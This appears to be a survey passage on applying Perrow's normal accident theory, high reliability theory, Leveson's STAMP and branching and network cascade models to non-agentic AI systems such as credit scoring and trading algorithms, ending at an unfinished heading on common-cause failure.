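# Normal accidents and tight coupling in non-agentic AI systems

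## Non-agentic AI, coupling and the scale of accidents

A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures, often small, interact in a way the system's designers did not anticipate. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Perrow (2001) writes in *Accidents, Normal* that four things failed together, and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. By his account, the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators followed their training, and more than half of the core melted.

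No part of that reactor had goals, and neither do many AI systems, such as models that score loan applications or label objects in camera images. People and machines still act on what these models produce. Some of their failures stop early and others spread, and it is an open question whether any could cause catastrophic harm or only serious harm.

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns systems that pursue goals and escape human control. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building powerful AI without agency to avoid this danger. But a system that remains under human control can still take part in an accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the simplest routes: a well-meaning user follows a wrong recommendation, or software carries out an output without adequate checks. It also points out that a fairly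 limited system can become highly consequential if enough people deploy it, or if it sits in a critical enough place. A good test score doesn't rule out accidents either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, applies systems safety engineering to AI and stresses that many accidents occur while every part works as intended.

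### What counts as non-agentic

A non-agentic system maps inputs to outputs by a fixed or learned rule and does not plan towards goals of its own. The clearest examples are credit and fraud scoring models, which turn details of a person or a payment into a number. Other examples are perception models, which identify what a camera or radar has picked up, and language-model pipelines in which a programmer has fixed every step beforehand. Execution algorithms, which split a large share order into small ones and feed them to the market by rule, are also non-agentic. One of them was selling during the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief collapse and rebound of US share prices.

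The definition excludes systems that work out their own course of action. A coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits files, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail is clearly an agent. Other cases are harder to classify. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, found no widely accepted definition and instead used four properties that a system may have to varying degrees: it can reach a goal without precise instructions, it affects the world with little human mediation, it acts as if pursuing an objective, and it makes and carries out long plans. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), requires at least the level of autonomy at which user and system plan, delegate and execute together. The boundary matters in practice because developers now deploy many frontier models of 2026 as agents, and the same model can be part of a fixed pipeline in one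 product and choose its own actions in another.

Bengio and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, but they break it into parts, which makes it easier to see where a given system falls short. An agent needs affordances (a range of things it can do), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but by their test it gains one if its maker counts errors on one class double. A bank that penalises missed fraud more heavily than false alarms has therefore given its fraud model a preference of sorts. The model is still far from being an agent, because it can only emit a score and keeps no lasting state that would let it pursue a goal.

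**Trading programs that learn from reward.** In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its rule to collect more. If the actions are orders and the reward is profit, the result is a trading program. The technical literature routinely calls such a program an "agent", but the word implies little about it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes a classic textbook definition that covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. By that definition, a thermostat is also an agent.

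Stricter tests make a trading program harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues call a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and a trading program trained on profit prefers gain to loss in the same way. They also count a network that proposes a move instantly as planning implicitly. But the trading program has a narrow range of actions, since it can only buy, sell or wait. Bengio and colleagues place driverless cars among "narrow agentic" systems, and by analogy a trading program that learns probably belongs there too. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adopts a definition with three elements: action generation, a model of outcomes and adaptation. A program that keeps learning from the live market adapts, but one whose owner froze its rule after training no longer does.

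Such programs count as non-agentic here as long as they pick from a fixed menu of orders by a learned rule and do not search through plans. This is a judgement call. A reader who strictly applies the three-part test of Bengio and colleagues will classify them as agentic, so results about learning traders are relevant to agentless accidents only with that qualification.

**Language models with tools.** A language model can use software tools, such as a search engine, a database or a function that issues refunds, without being an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code determines the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", but here only agents count as agentic. A pipeline that drafts marketing copy and then translates it is therefore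 non-agentic, even if it consults a database at each step.

In Anthropic's "orchestrator-workers" workflow, a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody specified beforehand and hands them to other models. Because the model chooses the steps, this pattern counts as agentic even though it is labelled a workflow. Classifying such cases depends on who or what picks the next step. Inspecting the model alone is not enough because, as Bengio and colleagues note, ordinary tuning already gives chat models some goal-directedness, and even an untuned model will behave like an agent if the surrounding software keeps giving it a goal.

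### Complexity, coupling and slack

Perrow's claim that some systems will have accidents however hard people try rests on two properties. The first, **interactive complexity**, is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways. A system with many parts can still be easy to follow if they form a chain of simple links, and Perrow calls such systems linear. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more complex than its list of equipment suggests, because trouble at either stage can show up at the other. Feedback loops, interacting controls and having to infer the system's state from indirect readings also add to complexity.

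**Tight coupling** means that a link between parts has so little slack that a change in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. **Slack** is spare time, capacity or substitutes. In a tightly coupled process, nobody can delay a step, reorder the sequence or switch to another method. Perrow adds that loosely coupled systems often have buffers and substitutes by luck, but designers have to build them into tightly coupled ones. A tightly coupled system is therefore likely to have no buffer against an emergency its designers did not imagine.

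The two properties vary independently, as four familiar systems show.

| System | Interactions | Coupling | When one part fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | Complex | Tight | Small failures can combine unseen and spread before operators understand them |
| Dam | Linear | Tight | The fault is comprehensible, but nobody can isolate it |
| University | Complex | Loose | A colleague covers for the absent teacher; a dean can delay or retract a bad decision |
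| Assembly line | Linear | Loose, where parts can pile up between stations | The fault does not interact unexpectedly with others further along |

A system's position on this grid can change. Perrow notes that air traffic control became somewhat less tightly coupled once technology made separation rules and narrow routes feasible.

A machine-learning model cannot be classified by complexity and coupling on its own, because both are properties of the system around it. Suppose a lender's model produces a credit score and a loan officer has a week to consider it. The officer can telephone the applicant, notice that an income figure has an extra zero, and correct it. If the same score instead triggers an automatic refusal, which another lender's software picks up within seconds, the model is unchanged but the officer no longer has a week to catch the error. A learned model does tend to make the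 system more complex, since its users often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports a similar argument from Maas (2018) that narrow AI applications are also prone to normal accidents, partly because they are complex and opaque and partly because they interact so fast. This argument gives a reason to expect such accidents but does not indicate how large they would be.

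Failures reach many parts of a system in two ways, which call for different remedies. In a **cascade**, a failure passes from one part to another. Perrow's example is a dam, where nobody can seal off the broken component, so its failure causes others to fail. In a **common-cause failure**, several parts fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or an error, and no failure has to pass between them. If forty banks buy the same fraud score and the supplier ships a faulty update overnight, all forty will block the same honest customers in the morning.

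Extra time between the parts can stop a cascade by giving someone the chance to break the link. It would have done little for the forty banks, which had no link between them. They needed a second supplier, or at least to install the update on different days. A monoculture exists when many users rely on the same model, body of data or supplier. Its danger is easy to overlook because each user's system may look simple and well buffered when examined alone. Cascades and monocultures can also combine, as they would if the blocked customers missed payments and their creditors' software reacted.

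### Two thresholds of catastrophe

"Catastrophic" has no agreed meaning, and proposed definitions differ by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, require serious damage on a global scale. They include an event that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately leave the range between these figures vague.

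Their partial list of past disasters with more than 10 million deaths consists of wars, famines, epidemics, conquests and persecutions, and includes no industrial or technical accidents. That is weak evidence about the future, and their own candidates for global catastrophe include nuclear accidents, scientific experiments out of control and economic collapse. They also observe that in many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes from secondary effects on social order. An accident with no agent behind it would probably need such effects to cause close to 10 million deaths.

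California's Senate Bill 53 sets a far lower threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident. Legislators changed the casualty threshold, which is 100 people in an earlier California Assembly committee analysis and 50 in a later Assembly analysis.

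Bostrom and Cirkovic's death toll is 200,000 times the statute's casualty figure, and their sum of money 10,000 times the statute's. But the statute also restricts what kind of incident counts. The frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
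- engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a frontier model, left unsupervised, breaks into a hospital network and disables equipment, and 60 patients die. If the risk was foreseeable and material, the incident is catastrophic under the statute, but it is five orders of magnitude too small to be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's measure. If the same 60 patients die because a dosing model misread a unit of measurement, the toll still exceeds the statute's threshold, but the case falls outside its definition. Trading programs far too small to be frontier models could in principle destroy 10 trillion dollars, which would be a global catastrophe for Bostrom and Cirkovic but not a "catastrophic risk" in California.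 A model without agency could most plainly meet the first of the statute's three kinds of conduct, since answering questions is enough, though that would usually be misuse rather than an accident. The statute also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed, which lawyers could dispute for years after a system accident because its causes are spread over many parts.

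In this section, catastrophic scale means harm of the order Bostrom and Cirkovic describe, except where the text expressly refers to the California statute. Serious scale covers deaths, ruined lives and large financial losses below that level, and the term is vague unless figures accompany it. Perrow uses "catastrophic potential" more broadly, for cases where a single event could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas of land. The gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, was a catastrophe in his sense, killing between 4,000 and 10,000 people by the estimates he cites. That toll is far above the California statute's figure, but even the upper estimate of 10,000 only equals the number Bostrom and Cirkovic give as too low to qualify.

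Perrow, however, attributes Bhopal to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers, so it was not a system accident. He does regard Three Mile Island as a system accident, but it stopped short of catastrophe. How an accident happens is separate from how much harm it does, and the harm depends heavily on the surroundings. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions, such as the wrong wind or a nearby population with no warning, had not coincided.

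## Theories of why complex systems fail

Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, and the other was in a newly installed safety device. For Perrow, the accident mattered because these failures were so ordinary. He reasons in *Accidents, Normal* that any part of a system can fail, as can its design, procedures and operators, so engineers add alarms, buffers and spare parts to protect against the failures they foresee. A system accident gets past these protections because it comes from a combination of failures that nobody foresaw. With tight coupling, the damage spreads before the operators can work out what is happening.

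The operators at Three Mile Island reduced the high-pressure water injection, as their training required, and later took the blame for it. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could make instrument readings misleading, or that zirconium in the core could react with water. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident understood the problem. Without that person's insight, Perrow writes, the whole core could have melted, breached the containment and released large amounts of radioactivity.

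### Why Perrow thought trying harder would not work

Perrow's objection to relying on better operators with more authority is that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of control. When small failures interact unexpectedly, only the people close to the equipment can make sense of them, so control has to be decentralised to let them act on what they see. But a tightly coupled process is fast and has a fixed sequence, and only the top of the organisation can see the state of the whole, so control has to be centralised, with everyone else carrying out instructions at once. A reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators would have to use their own judgement while also following orders immediately.

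Perrow called combining centralised and decentralised control difficult and "perhaps impossible". He found that risky systems were usually too centralised, partly because managers like centralisation, though he conceded that immediate central responses had advantages.

Perrow argued that adding safeguards does not solve the problem of normal accidents, because safety devices and duplicate parts make a system more complex, can interact with it in unplanned ways, and encourage overconfidence (summarised in Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*). He therefore wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled, even if this made them considerably less efficient.

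In this argument, an "inevitable" accident can still be rare. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year. Over 40 years its chance is about 0.4 per cent, but a thousand such plants would have about four accidents. The short note *Perrow's `System Accidents'* objects that the theory's wording leaves a gap, because complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which cannot cause an accident until something else happens. The theory therefore needs a steady supply of small failures. Perrow thinks this is safe to assume, and adds that the supply grows when managers push for more output.

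### What turns an accident into a catastrophe

A system accident can kill many people only if the system contains something that can kill them, such as a large volume of toxic gas. Perrow treats this as a separate condition. The surroundings also matter, as they did at Bhopal. In 1974 an explosion devastated the Flixborough chemical plant in England and part of the nearby town, but it was a Saturday, so few workers were on site and most of the townspeople were away shopping. In 1963 a landslide into the reservoir behind the Vaiont dam in Italy sent a wave over the top, killing about 2,000 people in the valley below, who had no warning. When the Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976, people had a few hours' warning, and only a few died.

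A model that scores loan applications contains nothing that could itself cause a catastrophe. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, observe that current AI can do only as much harm as the power people put under its control allows. The catastrophic potential of a non-agentic system therefore depends on what its output controls, such as a valve, a weapon or a list of people entitled to food rations.

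Perrow lists banking and finance among complex, tightly coupled systems. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) treats the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident, with unusually high mortgage defaults as the component failure that set it off. Perrow disagrees in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010). He accepts that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but blames people in key positions who knew how much risk they were imposing on their firms, their clients and the public. In his view, the structure only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive. He still concedes a lot to the structural explanation, because his account implies that coupling can enlarge a disaster it did not cause.

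Perrow also came to think that the world was less tightly coupled than he had feared. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers mishandled the date, but faulty cash machines, credit card systems and power plants did not cause failures in one another. Extensive repairs beforehand had helped, and so had everyone watching for trouble. He concluded in *Accidents, Normal* that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as a reactor or an aircraft. Between such systems there may be enough slack, including alternative routes that nobody planned, to keep a failure in one from spreading to others.

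### High reliability theory and Sagan's test

While Perrow was explaining accidents, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know why some organisations doing dangerous work had so few. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. According to a recollection in *Organizing for Reliability*, they were interested partly because theorists assumed organisations learn by trial and error, but these organisations might not survive their first error. Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

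Such organisations treat small anomalies as warnings, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to daily operations. They also prepare to recover from errors, and in a crisis they let the person who knows most decide, whatever that person's rank. This last habit is their answer to Perrow's dilemma. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that the organisation centralises its goals and culture through training and decentralises its decisions. A junior sailor can then act alone and still do roughly what the captain would have wanted.

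The evidence for high reliability theory is not decisive. Its researchers picked organisations with excellent records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and still failed. Most of the organisations they praised were also public bodies, often monopolies. Min and Borch point out that such bodies rarely face competition or shareholders wanting more profit, whereas a company racing to release a model faces both. Normal accident theory also predicts that accidents will be rare, so a few decades without one do not refute it.

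The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test normal accident theory against high reliability theory by asking which better explained accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. He concluded that high reliability theory explained them less well. He was also pessimistic because people in such organisations have limited ability to understand what is happening, and groups within them put their own interests ahead of safety. As a result, training was ineffective and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents. Sagan also argued that backup devices may do more harm than good. This summary comes from Perrow, who developed the theory Sagan favoured. A defender of high reliability theory could fairly point out that none of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear war.

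La Porte's reply to Sagan, *A strawman speaks up*, was less hostile to Perrow's approach than its title suggests. In a passage that Williams and Yampolskiy quote, he values normal accident analysis as a way to counter decision-makers who make unrealistic assumptions about systems they only nominally control. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia later tried to reconcile the two theories over time, using high reliability theory to explain an organisation's years of safe operation and Perrow's theory to explain the eventual accident. On their account, as Williams and Yampolskiy report it, an organisation starts out reliable, but its staff gradually depart from written procedure because the shortcuts work. The parts of the system become less coordinated, and nobody notices while conditions are calm. When an emergency requires close coordination, the staff are no longer ready for it, and a normal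 accident follows. Shrivastava and his co-authors also remark that the inevitability of an accident hardly matters in practice if it would take longer to occur than the system will run.

Both theories tend to look at one plant or organisation and neglect its surroundings. Min and Borch found this a serious limitation when they studied automated trading, using 189 interviews and fieldwork inside a trading firm. They recommend high-reliability practices to such firms but argue that, under some market conditions, the same practices can make the whole market less stable. A firm that stops trading when prices look wrong protects itself, but if many firms stop in the same minute, anyone who still has to sell finds no buyers.

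### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of the design and how the parts interact. She therefore rejects the assumption, behind much of safety engineering, that accidents begin with something breaking. She argues that safety should be treated as a problem of control, which duplicating parts will not solve. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also argue that findings from high reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

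Suppose a bank's fraud model flags a legitimate payment as suspicious, and the payment system freezes the account. The call centre's software puts customers with the largest available balance first, and a frozen account shows a balance of zero, so the wrongly blocked customer waits at the back of the queue. Every component has met its specification, so a search for a broken one would find nothing. The system has no way to report the mistake to someone who can unfreeze the account.

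Analysts use Leveson's method, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), to look for gaps of this kind. They first define the losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators, and what feedback each controller receives. They can use the map to search for ways the system could enter a hazard, a state that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. They can then add a control to bring the system out of the hazard or, better, redesign the system so that it can never enter it.

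Perrow would ask why these extra controls do not simply add complexity. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs, supports Leveson's answer that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Controls are dangerous when they are added afterwards and drift out of step with the real system. Removing the hazard altogether reduces both risk and complexity. This is a good answer to the claim that safeguards always backfire, but it depends on the quality of the model. Kroll and his colleagues admit that a STAMP analysis is valid only within the frame it sets, and that a very detailed one may tempt people to think the system is safe. The model would also omit the unforeseen interactions that Perrow worried about.

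### Hopkins's objection

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined for anyone to be sure which accidents it covers, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. He also thinks that attempts to extend the theory by adding group interests and power, as Sagan did, replace it rather than expand it.

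Perrow accepts that system accidents are rare and that preventable accidents from component failures are vastly more common. He can partly answer the criticism of his definitions, because Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker devised measures of complexity and coupling for petrochemical plants. Perrow reports in *Accidents, Normal* that the measures worked and the results supported his theory. This suggests that complexity and coupling can be measured in at least one industry, although the assessment is Perrow's own.

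Disagreement over Chernobyl suggests that Hopkins is still largely right. Perrow classes the accident, like Bhopal, as the product of avoidable mistakes rather than a system accident. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, write that it unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses it as an example both of harmful interaction among components that individually worked as intended and of a rushed construction programme that ignored known hazards. If informed readers cannot agree on whether such a famous accident fits the theory, it would be hard for any accident to refute it.

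### The theory applied to AI

Matthijs Maas brought normal accident theory to AI in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents", which is the source of the argument about opacity and speed mentioned earlier. Min and Borch describe his paper as a conceptual discussion, and most of the works that followed it are also conceptual.

Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a form for engineers to fill in. For each thing an AI system can affect, the engineer rates coupling and complexity and reads the risk of a system accident from a grid. Loose coupling with linear interactions gives "low", and tight coupling with complex interactions gives "catastrophic". A second grid estimates the damage from the energy in the system and from how far its use has outpaced people's understanding of it. To judge whether anyone could intervene in time, the engineer also records how long the output takes to have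 an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often a person looks, and how easily that person could correct a fault. These four questions are probably the most useful part of the scheme, because they define slack in terms an engineer can check.

Williams and Yampolskiy's grids are less convincing. They concede that finer grades of coupling would be arbitrary and that complexity is subjective, because a system that baffles a beginner may seem simple to an experienced operator. They rate the posts of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as a "catastrophic" system accident risk, although the worst damage they list is a loss of reputation. Tay was also a poor example of an accident, since users had deliberately manipulated it into producing hate speech. Where the risk is medium or higher, they advise adding centralised control around the AI component, although Perrow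 thought complex interactions required decentralised control.

Bianchi and colleagues add availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Availability matters because anyone can download an AI model and run it on ordinary hardware, while few people can build a reactor. The places where something could go wrong are therefore spread across the world. Incompleteness means that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do worse on unfamiliar data, whereas engineers expect a power plant to work under normal conditions. Bianchi and colleagues say that whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time depends on what happens the rest of the time.

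Researchers who applied Perrow's chart to AI placed the systems of their day with universities, as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to tighten as developers combined models. For a car that takes spoken commands through a language model, they suggested loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation. Their placement is already out of date, since developers now routinely chain models in fixed workflows of the kind Anthropic describes.

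They also wrote that they did not expect fatal risks from AI soon. Yet they mention in their introduction an automated system in India that denied food rations to an applicant, who then starved. Harm from an administrative decision like this is easy to miss when looking for physical accidents such as explosions.

Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs think that blaming disasters on unforeseeable interactions excuses organisations too easily. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and, for social, political and economic reasons, did not act. Engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather could endanger the space shuttle Challenger, but managers launched it anyway. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model,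 and about two and a half years later it collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. The paper argues that AI companies have the same habits, including permanent haste and hostility to bad news.

This disagreement with Perrow is narrower than it first appears, because he too says that most accidents are preventable and that production pressure makes them more likely. But he also warns that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, without anyone checking the plants that had A and B and no accident. His warning applies to Kroll and his co-authors as well. Ignored warnings may be just as common in organisations where nothing went wrong, and a list of disasters cannot show whether they are.

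One of their AI examples also fits their thesis badly. A model for allocating care to high-risk patients used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Because less was spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers were concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would produce it, so managers were hardly ignoring a known hazard. It was not a system accident either, because a single design error was enough to cause the problem without any other failure.

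Kroll and his co-authors offer a remedy that software companies already use. In site reliability engineering, a company agrees in advance how much downtime a service may have, so that it decides when to stop before there is any pressure to carry on. Once the service exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features. Managers can override the rule, but they must explain why in a written review.

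### Ranking systems without measuring the risk

Perrow's chart shows that a chemical plant is more prone to system accidents than an assembly line, and that shortening the delay between a credit score and its effects makes a lender's system more dangerous. The chart gives no rates, so the lender cannot use it to estimate whether to expect an accident every ten years or every ten thousand. Leveson argues that the probability of an accident is unknowable. The usual estimate multiplies the failure rates of the components, which leaves out accidents where no component fails and understates the probability of accidents where several fail for the same reason.

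The theories are even less help in estimating how large an accident could be. Williams and Yampolskiy ask engineers to estimate the most damage a component could do, and illustrate the difficulty with one that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One analyst might assume that the backup will work and put the loss at a day's production. Another might assume that the backup fails too and the core is lost, and a third that the containment also fails and millions of people are at risk. The estimate can be difficult even for a household appliance. Williams and Yampolskiy put the worst damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at a few hundred dollars, but add in a footnote that a similar robot got tangled in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her.

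## Mathematical models of how failures spread or stop

Unlike Perrow's chart, some simple mathematical models can estimate how many further failures to expect after one occurs, given the necessary data. Most come from the study of epidemics, power grids and nuclear safety, and researchers have only begun to fit them to AI systems.

### The branching model

Suppose that each failure causes R others on average, and each of those causes R more. Starting from one failure, the expected total is 1 + R + R<sup>2</sup> + R<sup>3</sup> and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−R) as long as R is below 1. An R of 0.5 gives a total of 2, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. The same increase in R adds more failures when R is closer to 1. An increase of 0.09 adds less than half a failure to the total if R starts at 0.50, but 90 failures if it starts at 0.90.

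Cascades vary widely in size around these averages. Modellers usually assume that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, which suits systems where many parts each have a small chance of failing. Under this assumption, with an R of 0.9, more than half of all cascades end after one or two failures, and a few very long ones bring the average up to 10. An organisation can therefore see many trivial incidents and still have an R close to 1.

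*An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) describes cascades at and above that limit. When R is exactly 1, the probability of a cascade falls only slowly as its size increases, and a total of 1,000 failures is roughly a thousand times less likely than a total of 10. When R is above 1, a cascade may still die out early by luck, with a chance of about 69 per cent if R is 1.2 and there is one initial failure. Otherwise the failures multiply until no parts are left to fail or something inhibits them.

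Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, measured R for power lines using 8,864 automatic outages that a North American utility had recorded over ten years. They counted outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, and outages within a cascade more than a minute apart as separate stages. Dividing the number of outages in each stage by the number in the stage before gave an average R of 0.29. R rose from 0.18 at the first step before levelling off at about 0.75, presumably because each outage weakened the grid. A branching model with this rising R closely matched the observed distribution of cascade sizes.

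R also depends on conditions. Dobson later analysed similar data in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (2018) and estimated that 0.4 per cent of cascades reach ten or more stages in the absence of storms, compared with 3.7 per cent during them. Part of that difference may have causes other than propagation. A storm can bring down several lines within an hour without any of them affecting another, and timestamps alone are not enough to tell this apart from a cascade.

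### What R means for an AI system

In an AI deployment, R is the number of people or programs that use each output, multiplied by the chance that each one passes an error on. If ten programs use each output and each catches 95 per cent of the errors it receives, R is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5, and one error leads to an expected total of 2 errors, including the first. If the programs catch only 91 per cent, R is 0.9 and the expected total rises to 10. At 89 per cent, R is 1.1 and the error can spread through the whole system.

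Orban's *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this formula to institutions that rely on AI. In its simplest case, if a decision affects ten others, more than 90 per cent of errors must be detected to keep them from multiplying. If it affects fifty, the threshold is about 98 per cent. These figures are illustrations, and Orban did not measure the number of affected decisions or the detection rate.

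R cannot be estimated from the number of users alone. If a chatbot gives a million people the same wrong answer and none of them passes it on, R is zero from then on. When R is below 1, the expected total number of failures is the initial number multiplied by 1/(1−R). If R is 0.9, a faulty update that causes 100,000 machines to fail would therefore lead to an expected total of a million failures. An accident can be large even when R stays below 1, provided it starts in many places or each failure does great harm.

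Counting only one kind of failure can also make R look too small. Suppose every corrupted record leads on average to 0.5 more corrupted records and 0.6 wrong decisions, while every wrong decision leads to 0.5 more wrong decisions and 0.6 corrupted records. An auditor who followed only the records would find an R of 0.5, although each failure causes 1.1 others. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) found a similar effect in simulated power failures in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*. Their estimates put the grid closer to the critical point when they counted how different types of outage influenced one another.

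### Threshold cascades

In the branching model, each failed neighbour has a separate chance of making a part fail. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) instead assumed that a part, or node, changes state once a certain fraction of its neighbours have. For example, an automated lender might block a merchant if at least a fifth of the other lenders it consults have blocked that merchant. A lender that consults four others would then block the merchant after a single mistaken block, while one that consults ten would need two.

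Watts called a node vulnerable if one changed neighbour is enough to tip it. A small shock can spread widely only if vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends through the network. He expressed this as a condition:

Σ k(k−1) ρ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> > z

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρ<sub>k</sub> is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing the left side by z gives the branching model's R, counted over vulnerable nodes only. The condition holds when this R exceeds 1.

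In this model, extra links give a failure more routes to spread, but they also make each neighbour a smaller fraction of a node's total, so one neighbour's failure is less likely to make the node fail. With a threshold of 0.18, Watts found that system-wide cascades were possible when nodes had on average between about one and six neighbours. At an average of 6.14, near the upper end of this range, he ran 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 nodes, and only one produced a system-wide cascade. The initial shock in that trial looked no different from those in the others. A long record without a serious accident is therefore poor evidence that a densely connected network is safe.

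The safe region is also less safe than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes an infinite network. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports that simulated networks of 10,000 nodes sometimes failed completely even when they were well inside that region. Watts's condition also applies only to small initial shocks. The lender that consults ten others can ignore one mistaken block, but it will react if the same faulty update makes two of the ten block the merchant at once.

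### Why interdependent networks can collapse abruptly

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009 preprint of work published in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled pairs of networks that depend on each other. In their example, the stations in a power grid rely on computers for control, and the computers rely on the stations for electricity. Every node in one network depends on exactly one node in the other, and a node works only while it is connected to the main body of its own network.

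The process starts when a random set of nodes fails in the first network. Their partners in the second network fail too, which cuts other nodes off from the main body of that network. The partners of the cut-off nodes then fail in the first network, which cuts off more nodes there. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until they stop or no working nodes are left.

A single random network with an average of four links per node collapses only when fewer than 25 per cent of its nodes remain after the initial failure, but a pair of such networks that depend on each other collapses when fewer than about 61 per cent remain. If a is the average number of links per node, these thresholds, as fractions of the nodes, are 1/a and 2.4554/a.

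The pair also collapses abruptly, whereas the working part of a single network shrinks gradually towards zero as more nodes fail. About 31 per cent of the pair's nodes still work just above the critical point, and none do just below it. Above the critical point, each round of losses is smaller than the last, and the pair settles at a stable size. Below it, the only stable size is zero, so the losses continue until no nodes work. An operator watching the number of working nodes would see a moderately damaged system and have little warning that a few more failures would bring down the rest.

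Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the nodes with many links, protect a single network against random failures but not an interdependent pair. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. This is a reason for caution about a heavily used AI service that needs an obscure database to run. Real dependencies are rarely as strict as the model's, though, because a service may have a backup or keep working for a while without the system it depends on.

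*SoK* (2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, considers it plausible that AI creates new links of this kind. It adds that failures between physical systems often take hours to spread, giving operators time to respond, while failures that pass through AI may spread at the speed of automation. It acknowledges that empirical evidence is sparse.

### Common-cause failure

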